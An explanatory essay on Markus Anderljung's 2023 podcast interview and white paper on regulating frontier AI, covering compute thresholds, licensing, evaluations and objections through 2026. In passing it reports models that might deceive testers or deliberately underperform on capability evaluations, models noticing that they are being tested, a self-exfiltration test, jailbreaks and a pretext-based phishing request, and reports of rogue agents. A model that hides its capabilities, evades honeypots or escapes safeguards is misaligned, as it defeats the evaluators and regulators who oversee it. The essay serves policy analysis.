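# Markus Anderljung's 80,000 Hours interview on regulating frontier AI (2023)

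## Who is Markus Anderljung, and why did he want rules for frontier AI models?

Markus Anderljung studies AI governance, or how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. On 10 July 2023 he was the guest on episode 156 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. When the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked what he most wanted governments to do, he said they should regulate the development of the most capable AI models, beginning with the next generation.

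At the time of the interview, Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the centre has worked since 2016 to help "key institutions make better decisions" about AI, partly through research and expert advice. Anderljung had spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI. According to his GovAI staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*, he was later a vice-chair of the group that drew up an EU code of practice on general-purpose AI. GovAI now lists him as a Principal Researcher.

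Much of what Anderljung told Rodriguez came from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues that had appeared four days earlier. He said it had 26 authors, but the posted version lists 24. They include academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would be among those regulated. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim. Anderljung told listeners that he would mostly summarise the paper but would add opinions that some co-authors did not share. The main one is his enthusiasm for licensing.

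A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception. They thought that no model in use in mid-2023 had such capabilities, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might. Their definition excludes narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that found over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. People who build a tool like that on purpose know what it is for, so more ordinary laws can deal with it.

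In the episode, Anderljung used "frontier" more loosely, for broadly capable models that extend what AI can do. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops held in the summer of 2023, pointed out that cutting-edge models and models above a fixed level of danger are different classes. The distinction matters when someone has to set a threshold, because the cutting edge moves every year, while the set of models above a fixed level of danger only grows and eventually includes models far behind the cutting edge. Toner and Fist preferred to regulate the cutting edge, as did some of the paper's 24 authors, who included Fist.

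Anderljung singled out frontier models for two reasons. First, he expected a small number of systems to carry much of the risk from AI, with most other products building on top of them. He said this forecast might be wrong, but if it held, regulation would also be more manageable, because only a handful of well-known companies would be building the models that mattered. Second, he thought lawmakers would neglect these systems by default. Legislators tend to write rules of the form "if you use AI for this purpose in this sector, you must do the following". A rule about AI in hospitals does nothing about a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, because the rule applies only to hospitals.

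### Three problems

The paper's case for intervening early rests on three problems: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

One reason Anderljung wanted rules was that frontier models can develop capabilities unexpectedly. Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of text and measure its loss, which is roughly its rate of error at that task. Loss falls quite predictably as they add computation, data and parameters, but it is a poor guide to what people want to know, such as whether the model can write software or plan an attack. Anderljung gave the example of multiplying two three-digit numbers, which language models did very badly until, at a certain scale, their performance improved sharply. He said the usual intuition is that a model first relies on plausible guesses (two four-digit numbers add up to a number with four or five digits), then learns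 the actual procedure and does reasonably well.

People can still discover unexpected capabilities after a model is released. Anderljung gave the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Models tended to answer, as many people do, that the ball costs ten cents. The same models gave the correct answer, five cents, when told to reason step by step. Users discovered this technique only some time after the models were released, and tests before release can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. The paper groups step-by-step prompting with other post-deployment enhancements, such as fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and access to tools like a calculator or a search engine.

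Researchers dispute whether skills really emerge suddenly. Some call the jumps a mirage created by the way people score the models. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 50% to 90% to 98%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all five right goes from 3% to 59% to 90%. Scoring only the whole answer therefore shows a leap where scoring each digit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and his colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not. They add that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure will forecast the score of interest. This last point seems decisive for a regulator. The critics may well be right about the shape of the curve, but a regulator deciding before release cannot use a measure chosen afterwards.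 Their criticism does suggest that better forecasting could shrink the problem, and Anderljung and his colleagues call for more research on it.

Even when a developer knows what a model can do, deploying it safely is hard. Developers do not know how to make a model reliably do what they intend, so it may use a dangerous capability by accident or, in more worrying scenarios, because it has learned to deceive. Users may also want it to do harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and start each conversation with instructions that the user cannot see, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around both safeguards, often by presenting the request as a game or a piece of fiction. In 2023 jailbreaks were becoming more complicated and more difficult, and Anderljung did not claim to know whether developers or users would win.

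Even if a model could not be tricked, preventing misuse would be difficult because harm depends on context. A colleague of Anderljung's got GPT-4 to draft a fraudulent email aimed at a particular politician by saying that he was a security researcher studying such attacks. Real security researchers make such requests for good reasons, and the text of a request doesn't show whether the person typing it is one of them. The paper also gives the example of copywriting, which is equally useful to a company and a propagandist.

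The proliferation problem begins with a difference in cost. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and very little, by comparison, to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned parameters that make it work), when a rival reproduces the result, or when somebody steals the model. Anderljung and colleagues collected some timings:

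| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers | Users posted the weights on public websites | about 1 week |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many benchmarks | about 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model | Other researchers reproduced it and released OpenFold | about 2 years |

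"Frontier AI Regulation" warns that these cases are not necessarily typical, and that some of the spread was harmless or good. The cases also measure different things. The seven months for Gopher is the time a wealthy rival needed to catch up. DeepMind did not announce the model for another year, so the figure is little guide to when a criminal could have had the same capability. LLaMA bears out the worry, because its developer tried to restrict access and lost control within days.

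Together, these problems lead to the scenario Anderljung said he feared. A company trains a model, tests it, adds safeguards and releases it. Some months later, users discover that it can do something that nobody had tested for and that the safeguards do not cover. By then, copies of the weights are all over the world and cannot be recalled. A rule that applies when "someone is using an AI model to do XYZ" comes too late, so the scrutiny has to happen before release, and perhaps before training.

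Each problem makes the others worse. If developers could reliably forecast a model's capabilities, they could build the right safeguards in advance, and if safeguards were reliable, an undiscovered capability would matter less. But the argument depends most on proliferation, because a company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards after learning of a problem. The paper recommends that companies keep this ability. For these models, the case for scrutiny before release depends on the risks of theft, imitation by rivals, and damage done before anybody notices. That case is weaker than the one for models with published weights, but it isn't negligible if the model could help someone create a pathogen.

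### Recognising a frontier model before it exists

A rule that applies this early has to identify the models it covers before they exist, so a regulator can't rely on capability tests. It can instead look at the data, the algorithms and the amount of computation, or compute, that the developer plans to use. Compute is the easiest of these to count. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step of arithmetic.

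The paper gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a compute threshold, and Anderljung gave the same number in the episode. In 2023 that was perhaps more than any model had used. The paper favors such a threshold because it is simple and objective, and because developers plan their training runs carefully enough to know beforehand whether they will cross it. Compute also correlates with capability and with developers' financial resources. At 2023 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost nearly $100 million or more, so any developer who crossed the threshold could afford to comply, and the rules would not cover universities and small firms. The paper makes no definite recommendation, but suggests a blanket exemption below about 10^26 FLOP as a starting point.

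Governments adopted similar thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

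Any such threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist compare it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into small ones. The paper describes a related loophole, in which one developer publishes a model that is below the threshold and another trains it further until it exceeds the threshold.

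The more serious drawback, which the authors admit in an appendix, is that algorithms improve, so a given amount of compute buys more capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using results from 38 benchmarks, and modelled a model's capability as

C = k log F + b

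where F is the training compute, k is the return to extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models, with k at about 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. This assumes that the rate stays constant and is the same for small training runs as for enormous ones, which Ho and colleagues also had to assume because they lacked data. Their estimate of k comes from just three families of Meta's LLaMA models, across which the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50. With a factor of 1 the threshold does not erode, while with a factor of 50 the three-year figure is 8 × 10^20. The figure of 4.6 × 10^23 is therefore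 an illustration, and is too uncertain to base a law on.

*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that a formula might help, lowering the threshold over time as models do better on standard tests, much as some sums of money in American law are adjusted for inflation. The paper does not work out a drawback of this approach. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, then at the same prices 4.6 × 10^23 costs about $460,000, and a rule that reaches down that far catches many of the small developers whom the threshold was supposed to spare. The two meanings of "frontier" conflict here, because a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who worries about a fixed danger has to lower it. Anderljung saw the difficulty. He said that if a model could help to make a biological weapon, its absolute capabilities are what count, and it hardly matters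 that somebody else has a better one. For some other dangers, it might be enough protection for defenders to have a stronger model.

By the end of 2026, compute thresholds had clearly become less reliable even for frontier models. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes the later stages of training, and thought this was really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much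 compute the dangerous capabilities need. Both points are fair, but a law with 10^26 operations as its only test would still miss models that plainly belong to the class Anderljung was discussing in 2023.

Replacing compute with another measure is also difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on training loss. Kaplan answered that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's examples included three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its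 o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

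## What would his proposal require of developers and governments?

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Anderljung listed four duties for developers of frontier models: assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, make the release decision depend on it, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. He and his colleagues set out the same four in the paper. He expected parts of the list to turn out wrong and wanted regulators to keep revising it.

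### What developers would have to do

The risk assessment covers whether the model can do anything dangerous and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its developer or user intends.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. Anderljung described one in the style of ARC Evals, a group that later became METR. The testers tell a model that its weights are on a particular server and that its goal is to copy itself onto another. They ask it to write a plan, criticise the plan, and then carry out the first step. A person sits between the model and the outside world, partly to stop it from doing real damage.

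Anderljung and colleagues want developers to run such tests during training as well as after it, because a training run can last months and a dangerous capability may appear halfway through. They also want developers to assess how much easier a model makes it to cause harm, compared with what is already available. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

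Anderljung admitted a weakness in these tests. Testers can show that a model is able to design a weapon by getting it to do so, but their failure doesn't prove that it can't, because a different prompt or an extra tool might have worked. He compared this testing to Karl Popper's account of science, in which people come to trust a theory after it survives attempts to refute it. If enough creative people try hard to make the system do something and keep failing, they may come to believe that it can't. He hoped that researchers would one day get closer to exhaustive testing, or even proof, but said they were definitely not there yet.

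The weakness is worse if a model may be hiding what it can do. Anderljung said this would leave testers in "a very tough spot", because a deceptive system has good reason to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Testers would then have to rely on tests of controllability, which he thought were harder to design. In one such test, called a honeypot, testers tell the model that a button would copy it to another machine and see whether it tries to press the button, which actually does nothing.

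Rodriguez said this sounded like trying to outsmart the model, which would only get harder. Anderljung agreed that it worried him. He wanted developers to combine such tests with safer training methods and with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. By late 2026 this was a practical problem, because some of the newest models often said they suspected they were being tested, so a model that left the button alone might have done so because it recognised the test.

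Anderljung wanted outsiders, as well as developers, to evaluate models. They would red team a model by trying to make it do things on a list of forbidden behaviours, and ideally they would earn more if they succeeded. They would also look at how the company manages risk and makes decisions. OpenAI had about 50 people red team GPT-4 over six months. Anderljung called that pretty good, but he thought it was probably not enough even for GPT-4 and expected it to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems. Anderljung and colleagues add that outside experts need proper access and enough time, since a shallow audit gives false assurance.

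Red teaming can do damage. Testing whether a model can steal a chief executive's password may require sending a real phishing email, so testers leave out the last step and attach a harmless file. Publishing the results is also risky, because other people learn that a model can do something dangerous and that it's worth trying.

Under Anderljung's proposal, a regulator would read outside reviews before deciding whether to allow a release. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a recent example, but METR cannot delay a release.

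The assessment then has to affect what the developer does. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels of risk, with an example of each:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones | Releases it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors closely, perhaps for 12 months |
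| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning, prohibits some uses and monitors strictly |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture on its own | Does not release it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

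Anderljung expected the usual result to be release with safeguards. When the tests are inconclusive, a developer may still release the model but has to keep some control over it while people look for problems. That seems to rule out publishing the weights of such a model during the monitoring period, since nobody can restrict access to a file that is already public.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, and again before any large update. It would also collect incident reports and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. Anderljung wanted developers and regulators to watch what people build with a model, particularly autonomous agents, and to read the forums where criminals swap advice on using it. He also suggested watermarking a model's output so social media companies could see where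 it ends up.

These duties had wide support in a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite: 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, and 98% agreed that they should have outsiders audit and red team their models. It is harder to make sure that companies do these things when a competitor is about to release something.

### What governments would have to do

Anderljung gave governments three tasks: to get standards written, to find out what developers are building, and to make sure that developers comply.

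Standards are needed because laws tend to use vague terms. A law may require frozen meals to be safe, but somebody has to decide how cold the storage must be and, in Anderljung's example, how many rat droppings per meal are acceptable. The EU's draft AI Act used phrases such as "sufficiently representative" data, whose meaning depends on who will use the product. Anderljung and colleagues want AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to work out such details for frontier models. Governments can help by funding research and by requiring that the AI systems they buy have been tested.

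The EU now has a document of this kind, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anderljung helped to draw up. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following the code. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission approved the code and OpenAI signed it, but it remains voluntary. The Act is binding, so a company that ignores the code must show compliance another way.

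The second task is regulatory visibility, which means the government knows which models companies are building and what risks those models pose. A regulator can ask companies to disclose this voluntarily, require them to report it, send in auditors, or protect whistleblowers. Anderljung and colleagues warn that the regulator must then keep the information secure, because records on every frontier model would be worth stealing.

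American states have made progress here. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who blow the whistle (Center Forward, 2026). New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

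Anderljung reviewed a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which first outlined the approach that California took. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes that approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This is weaker than what Anderljung proposed in 2023, because California holds each company to standards it writes for itself rather than to standards that apply to every frontier developer.

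The more usual way to enforce compliance is for a regulator to watch for violations and punish them. It can name offenders in public, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps releasing models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores repeated instructions to stop. Licensing instead requires a company to get government approval before it begins. If the main fear is a dangerous model that nobody can recall, a fine comes too late, so Anderljung's preference for licences is understandable.

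He favoured a regime with up to three levels of licence. A company would need one to be a frontier developer and another each time it released a frontier model. It would probably also need one for each new training run, though he was less certain about that. He estimated that companies were releasing fewer than a dozen such models a year, so the regulator would not have to handle many applications.

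He modelled this on how other industries are regulated. An aircraft maker gives the aviation regulator extensive documents to show that a new plane meets the requirements, and the regulator can send independent people to check. Drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. Banks need a licence to operate and must hand over documents when the regulator asks, and at some large banks an official sits in on certain meetings. Anderljung said that this sounds like a lot if people think of AI as software, but quite ordinary if they think of it as a new aeroplane. The comparison is fair about the stakes he had in mind but weaker on method, since aviation regulators have established tests and, as Anderljung and colleagues admit, nobody had a robust set for frontier models.

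Approval at the development stage is rarer but has precedents. American law requires a special certificate to fly experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for treating AI development the same way. A thief can take a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and try them out on small groups, and some models may never go on sale.

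A developer's licence needn't depend on how much compute a company uses to train its models, an advantage Anderljung didn't mention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that build frontier models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, because rules based on training compute may soon be out of date. Anthropic, for example, could need a developer's licence even for a year in which its best models used under 10^26 operations.

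Anderljung is more cautious in the paper than he was in the episode. He and his co-authors present licensing as one option among several and reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. They thought that requiring it for 2023 models might be excessive.

US federal policy still relies on cooperation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in early June that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Under the order, the government asks companies to show it powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the testing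 framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball described the commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the two sides set the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord remains nonbinding.

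Members of Congress have gone further, though only in drafts. The House draft that Roll Call described would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would fine them up to $1 million a day for violations. Senate negotiators are working on a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judges unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) described the bill in September, before any text was public, in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill from the new Congress will have to survive a presidential veto.

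The Senate's blocking power would come close to Anderljung's release licence, but a company could go ahead unless the government objected, rather than having to wait for approval. A regulator short of staff or time would therefore let models through. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, nor do the three states. China comes closer. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for some public generative AI services, but the rule depends on a service's potential influence on public opinion, not on the model's capabilities.

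### One model from licence to reassessment

Suppose a company called Alder wants to build a model called Alder-3. Under the proposal, it would first apply for a developer's licence. The regulator would inspect its defences against theft, its register of safety incidents and its internal audit team, and Alder would agree to hand over documents on request.

Alder then applies to train the model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the compute of its last one. Anderljung mentioned a possible rule that would let a developer train a model only up to some fixed number of times bigger than one it had already shown to be safe. If the limit is ten times, Alder is within it. Alder's experiments on small versions suggest that the full model will be good at biology, so the regulator approves the run on condition that Alder tests the model's biology abilities partway through training.

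When training ends, Alder's staff and an outside red team spend two months testing the model. They find that it helps substantially with vaccine design. With enough prompting, it also predicts which changes would let a virus escape a vaccine, which puts it at the third of the four risk levels. Alder proposes to check the identity of anyone who uses it for biology, forbid fine-tuning and keep the weights private. The red team breaks one of the safeguards, Alder repairs it, and the regulator grants a release licence on those conditions.

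Three months later Alder repeats the assessment in its lighter form. By now users have connected the model to software that orders laboratory materials, and the combination can do much more than the model could alone. Alder can cut off that connection because the model runs on its own computers. It does so, reports the connection to the regulator and begins a full reassessment. If Alder had already published the weights, copies of the model would remain in circulation even if the regulator revoked all the company's licences.

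### Finding the developers who don't apply

Anderljung wasn't very worried about real developers like Alder, because he thought they would probably want to obey the law. A developer that trains a frontier model in secret is the harder problem, and he suggested combining several methods to address it.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could check that any customer using more than a certain amount has a licence or is doing something that doesn't need one. Regulators could ask businesses which models they use, which could reveal unlicensed ones. They could also require a hidden mark in every licensed model. A developer would repeat an odd sentence, such as "Markus Anderljung is a leprechaun from Wales", many times in the training data, and an inspector could later ask the model to complete it. The expected answer would identify the model as licensed, while any other answer may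 need explaining.

The checks on cloud customers become less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls, and Anderljung did not expect any of these measures to work for ever. He compared AI development to crossing a minefield. The leading developers go first and should find the mines before they step on them. Regulation then puts a flag beside each mine to keep others away, but some people will ignore the flags, so society also has to disarm the mines. Licensing gives society time to do this by keeping a gap between the most capable models and those that anyone can use. For example, DNA synthesis companies could use that time to start screening their orders for dangerous sequences.

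Anderljung thought it would be a mistake to regulate data centres according to where they are, since a company could easily escape a national licence by training its model in another country. He preferred to regulate access to the market, so that anyone offering a model to people in the EU or the United States would have to meet the local rules, wherever the model was trained. Few companies would give up that many customers to avoid the rules.

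Such a rule can also change what companies sell elsewhere. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers found it a nuisance to run two production lines and began to build cleaner cars for other states too, which became known as the California effect. Anderljung had written a report with Charlotte Siegmann on whether the EU's AI Act would have a similar effect, and in the episode he said it "probably" would. That depends on how early in production a requirement applies. If a company would need a separate training run to satisfy the EU, it will probably build one model to the EU's standard and sell it everywhere. But if a little fine-tuning at the end is enough, it can make a European version and leave the others unchanged.

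Regulators who rely on market access have less control over a model that a company keeps for its own use. Development licences are meant partly for such cases. A government could bar developers from selling anything in its market unless they met its rules during training, but that would be more aggressive than the rule that worked for cars.

A related effect has already appeared among American state lawmakers. New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, but in March 2026 the state amended it to match, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, suggested that as more states converge, their requirements could become a national standard in practice without an act of Congress. Congress could also stop this, since the House and Senate drafts would both override state AI laws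 to some extent.

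## What are the main objections, and how good are his replies?

When Rodriguez asked what might be wrong with his approach, Anderljung answered "quite a lot" and said that governments might act too early and that the industry might take control of its regulator. Critics of the paper soon raised other objections.

### Acting too early

In 2023 researchers knew little about how frontier models work or how to make them safe, so a government that wrote rules then might have written bad ones. Rules are also hard to change once companies have built their procedures around them. Anderljung and colleagues concede this and add that heavy rules could slow research on reliability and safety, which would make the original problem worse.

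Anderljung worried most that a standard that makes sense today would be too weak for later models. He couldn't think of a good example from another industry, though he believed this happened quite often. He described two ways to keep rules current. A law can refer to technical standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization keep revising, or it can state the intended outcome and let a regulator change the detailed requirements.

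He saw that this leaves a gap at the start. With good tests, a regulator could tell companies exactly what to test for. In 2023 it could only tell them to think of dangerous things their models might do and try their best to check for them, which leaves a lot of room for bad evaluations. He said he would put his regime in place at once if he could, but if he were guaranteed it either now or in a year, he might choose to wait. This weakens his case less than it seems to, because nobody was offering that guarantee. More than three years later, neither the United States nor the EU has such a regime.

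In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell make the objection more precise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes companies test a drug, then decides from the results whether they may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell find several ways in which this method fits frontier AI badly. For example, a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and it's unclear how much change makes it a new product.

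Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from trials on many patients. Nobody can yet do that for an AI catastrophe, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks and regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests assumed too small a fall in house prices. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

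Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Lighter AI rules could similarly produce the knowledge that licensing needs, though Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst disasters might be hard to recover from.

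Anderljung's reply therefore addresses the worry that standards will become hard to change, but not the lack of a test for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A regulator can revise a poor test, but without any test it has no fair basis for refusing a release. This is a reason to start with reporting and outside evaluation and add licences as the tests improve, which is closer to the paper's position than to the one he took in the episode.

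### Regulatory capture

Companies capture a regulator when they shape its rules in their own interest. Anderljung traced the problem mainly to regulators' reliance on the industry's expertise. A regulator setting requirements for frontier models needs advice from people who understand them, and most of those people work for the developers. They may recommend rules that are cheap for their employers to follow and difficult for competitors. People the regulator hires from the industry may also bring the industry's opinions with them.

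Anderljung thought concerns about regulatory capture were "a bit overblown". Drug companies do profit from rules that keep competitors out, but that doesn't show that the public would be better off without the rules. He cared about whether companies could distort rules so much that they were no longer worth having, and he doubted that there were many such cases. People can also notice capture and respond. He mentioned American boards that set electricity prices, some of which filled up with industry people and were later reformed or dissolved, though he admitted he didn't know the history very well.

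His remedies were to make people wait before moving between a regulator and a company, in either direction, and to involve enough outsiders that cynical lobbying would be obvious. The paper also suggests rotating officials between jobs and building up the government's own expertise. These measures are sensible, but a waiting period makes it harder to build that expertise because it keeps out some of the few people who know how to test a frontier model.

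Anderljung also thought people misread the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly asked for regulation, which looks like a ploy if companies only care about profit. From talking to people in the industry, he believed that some of its leaders meant it. They thought that AI could do great harm and that a legal minimum would protect a careful company from a careless rival. He may well have been right, but this doesn't answer the objection, because an executive who sincerely wants safety can also sincerely believe that their own company's procedures are the right standard.

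He also made a more cynical prediction, saying that companies usually fight regulation "tooth and nail" until they think it is really coming and then welcome it, perhaps because this helps them influence the details.

OpenAI's record fits this in part. By March 2025, the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China, Axios (2025) reported. The Trump administration was signalling a hands-off approach, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so the companies had little reason to fear federal regulation. By May 2026, the industry's campaign for a favorable federal law was failing. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described OpenAI lobbying state by state for safety laws the industry could accept. OpenAI had also pushed to toughen a California law it first opposed, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory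 national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other parts of the record fit less well. OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois, which go beyond what California and New York require. Politico reported that the endorsement pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. In September 2026, OpenAI supported a measure to require third-party reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

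Then, on 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, although Congress had passed none and might not do so. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. Among other things, the company asked for common testing protocols, incident reporting, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and alignment evaluations that models must pass before deployment. Stanciuc was sceptical, remarking that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

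*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. These facts suggest different motives. A company might request national rules because it is worried about safety, or because it wants a single rulebook instead of a different one in each state. The proposal is close to Anderljung's release licence if a government decides whether a model has passed its evaluation, but much weaker if the company decides.

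This suggests that capture is a bigger risk than Anderljung acknowledged, since the best-known developer is already helping shape the laws that will bind it. But that risk is a poor argument for having no regulator. As Rodriguez pointed out, any attempt to regulate AI runs the same risk, and without a regulator the companies write their own standards anyway.

### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

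On the day the episode came out, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a long attack on the paper. He argues that licensing could concentrate power so badly that it destroys the society it is supposed to protect.

He argues that nobody can guarantee a foundation model will never do harm, because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore make companies keep their models to themselves and sell access through a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The few people with full access can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

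If AI becomes as powerful as Anderljung and his co-authors fear, Howard says, these groups could become more powerful than any state, and the licensing board might be the most powerful body in the world. He says ambitious people would try to get onto the board or into the companies. Criminals would steal the weights, while governments and large firms would spend the $100 million or so it took to train their own model. The law-abiding public would have only the restricted service.

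Howard also thinks the controls would fail. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers, and a government could prevent this only by monitoring everyone's machines. He would rather give everybody access to the best models. He argues that most people are not malicious, and that many outside experts will find and counter threats better than a handful of employees.

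Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. They say that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse their control over AI. They call open models an important public good that lowers costs and helps academics hold developers to account. They propose powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, subsidies to help small developers comply, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems. For frontier models, they suggest holding back the weights until release is safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

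The comparison with software flaws is weak. A company can fix a flaw and then disclose it, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune away its safeguards, and nobody knows how to prevent that reliably. Howard is right that the delay has no obvious end for a very dangerous model. The discussion of remedies for concentrated power is also very brief, considering how much power the regime would create.

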